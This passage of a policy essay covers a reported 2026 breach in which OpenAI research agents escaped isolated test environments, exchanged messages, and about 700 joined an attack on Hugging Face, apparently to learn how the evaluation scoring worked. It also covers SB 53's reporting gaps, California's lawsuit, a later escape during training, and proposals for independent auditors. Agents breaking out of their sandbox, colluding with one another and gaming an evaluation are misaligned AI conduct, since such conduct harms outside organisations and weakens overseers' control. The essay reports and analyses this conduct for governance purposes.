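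Outside investigators added details that OpenAI's first announcement lacked. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions and found that the agents had accessed no customer content except five datasets. In an independent investigation published the same day as OpenAI's account, METR reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

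The investigators also disagreed about the motive. Hugging Face believed that the agent was looking for benchmark data and solutions. METR examined the agents' reasoning as well as their behaviour and concluded that they seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the evaluation's scoring program worked. A developer that wants to prevent another breach needs to know which account is right, and a victim's server records aren't enough to determine that.

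Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said the breach didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The law's definitions suggest why. Mayer Brown explains that loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Theft of a model's parameters also has to lead to injury. Another category covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, but the breach involved five datasets and fell far short of the 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage that define such a risk.

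The remaining category applies even without an injury. It covers cases where a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Agents that leave a test environment have clearly got past a control, but lawyers could disagree about whether the agents deceived OpenAI and whether a break-in at one company shows a greater risk of catastrophe.

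An earlier draft of SB 53 might have covered the breach. A California Assembly analysis lists amendments that narrowed the bill before it passed, including one that limited some categories of incident to those that cause harm. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom was wrong to prefer the narrower law. An authority needs to hear about near misses to prevent injuries, and by that standard a threshold of actual harm is too high.

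The EU's Code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, even if no one is hurt. But it is uncertain whether this duty would cover a research model that OpenAI hadn't released.

### What a subpoena can add

Other authorities started asking questions even though SB 53 hadn't required a report. Fifteen states demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The announcement refers to a model that OpenAI "released" in July, but OpenAI described it as mainly an internal research model. An authority that relies on public accounts can get a basic fact wrong, even when it has an interest in the case.

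According to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, California Attorney General Rob Bonta said in September that his office was examining OpenAI and Anthropic. His office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October, and he sued OpenAI on 16 November.

The complaint offers a useful comparison between publishing information and answering questions. It alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents, but had told investigators about more than 80. If so, OpenAI had made public no more than a third of them. The incidents were not necessarily successful attacks, and some may have been trivial, but readers of OpenAI's public reports had no way to judge the ones left out.

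These figures come from one side of a lawsuit. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports that Bonta also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. Both accounts may be partly true, since a company can answer one request fully and resist another.

Bonta claims that OpenAI created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. He didn't base the case on SB 53. Part of the Unfair Competition claim concerns misleading statements about safety, so OpenAI's own assurances have become evidence against it. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that OpenAI had assured the public that it tested models under strict controls and with constant oversight. Bonta alleges that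 the company ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping.

The state wants court orders requiring OpenAI to change its practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court found that each of the two named OpenAI entities committed one violation in each of 80 incidents, the penalties would total $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). It could also count violations differently, such as by the number of misleading statements. An order restricting how OpenAI trains and tests its models would probably cost the company far more than such penalties.

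OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that no court has ruled on the claims. In Bovens's terms, OpenAI has faced questions and may face consequences, but the forum has not yet passed judgement.

### Did disclosure change OpenAI's conduct?

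OpenAI says it responded to the breach by isolating its test environments more strictly, restricting their internet access, tightening control over model parameters and increasing monitoring. The changes also followed an internal investigation and weeks of bad publicity. Nobody can tell how much the company would have changed if Hugging Face had kept quiet, so the case is weak evidence that disclosure itself improves conduct.

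The changes may also have been incomplete. California alleges that on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, another agent escaped during a training run and accessed an outside chatbot. According to the complaint, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours until human reviewers stepped in. If that is accurate, OpenAI's procedure for acting on an alarm failed even though its monitoring worked.

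OpenAI's position on the law changed more clearly. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants SB 53 to require developers to monitor training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That wording would fit the Hugging Face breach even though nobody was injured. Engadget calls this a reversal because OpenAI opposed the bill in 2024, presumably meaning SB 1047, the stricter predecessor that Newsom vetoed. It is easier for a company to support a rule that also binds its competitors than to pay for extra precautions alone.

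Companies published more information for the transparency index, but this doesn't show that their conduct improved, since a company can answer more questions about its tests without improving the tests.

Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* reports that federal authorities have relied mostly on voluntary commitments and that Congress had not passed binding rules by late November. The Federal Trade Commission is reportedly investigating OpenAI over the breach. But the Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* objects that it is unclear which agency evaluates whether the industry is keeping its voluntary commitments, or what counts as breaking them. Cato worries that officials could punish companies arbitrarily. The same vagueness could also let a company break its commitments without consequence, because it would not have to answer to anyone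 in particular.

### Trust but verify

Supporters of the state laws call their approach "trust but verify", a principle from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). The fullest defence is the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), whose lead writer is Scott Singer. It argues that if lawmakers act before they understand a fast-changing technology, they may lock in bad rules, but if they wait, people may come to harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies have most of the expertise, so they design their own safety practices and disclose what supports them. Public bodies then check the claims.

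*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, also recommends starting with mandatory transparency, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. A rule that listed the correct safety tests in January 2026 might well have been out of date by December, whereas a company's framework can change within weeks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus in state and international rules on implementing and publishing safety frameworks.

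The Carnegie report doesn't present SB 53 as sufficient, and recommends that California strengthen independent evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The Hugging Face breach supports both points. Three contributors have since joined organisations with a direct interest in the law. One is at Anthropic, one from the advisory group is at OpenAI, and one is at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. The report discloses these moves, and they don't make its argument wrong, but they show how few people have the expertise to write, follow and enforce these laws.

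Critics object that the laws let developers set their own standards. Winshell's *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025) reported that legislators weakened SB 53 after the technology industry lobbied them. According to a California Legislature analysis, amendments removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030. Others reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, withdrew whistleblower protection from contractors and kept risk assessments for internally used models out of public view, according to the California Assembly analysis. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that earlier drafts also let the Attorney General update key definitions. In the final version, another department can only recommend updates to the Legislature. Most of these changes weakened the provisions for verifying what developers disclose.

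Binding a company to its own promises also rewards vague promises. Suppose one developer commits to having outsiders test every model for loss of control, and another commits to considering outside tests where appropriate. The first violates its framework if it misses one test, but the second can skip them all and still comply, and an Illinois auditor would have to pass it. Publication counteracts this a little, because customers and legislators can see which framework is stronger, though few customers choose a model by its policy on catastrophic risk.

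The critics are right about who decides what is safe enough. But the laws do have some force, because developers can no longer legally ignore their frameworks or knowingly mislead the public about following them. The approach most lacks independent checks, and the first compulsory ones in America are more than a year away.

California may move faster. In September 2026, Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. On 18 November, he released recommendations from a panel of four experts. The panel proposed mandatory baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Under the proposals, state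 officials could order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model.

The panel also wants developers to report critical incidents within 48 hours. A shorter deadline wouldn't have helped with Hugging Face, where the obstacle was the definition of an incident, but the panel recommends expanding incident reporting as well.

It would also let the state license auditors and consider having officials assign them to companies. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that Rif Saurous, a METR staff member, told a state Senate hearing that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so that the laboratories keep working with them. Illinois bans audit fees that depend on the findings, but a developer there can still hire a different auditor the following year.

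None of the panel's proposals had become law by 7 December, when the Legislature was due to return. Wiblin supports them in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* and notes that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through. If legislators adopt the baseline standards but let companies keep choosing their auditors, the pressure that Saurous described will remain.
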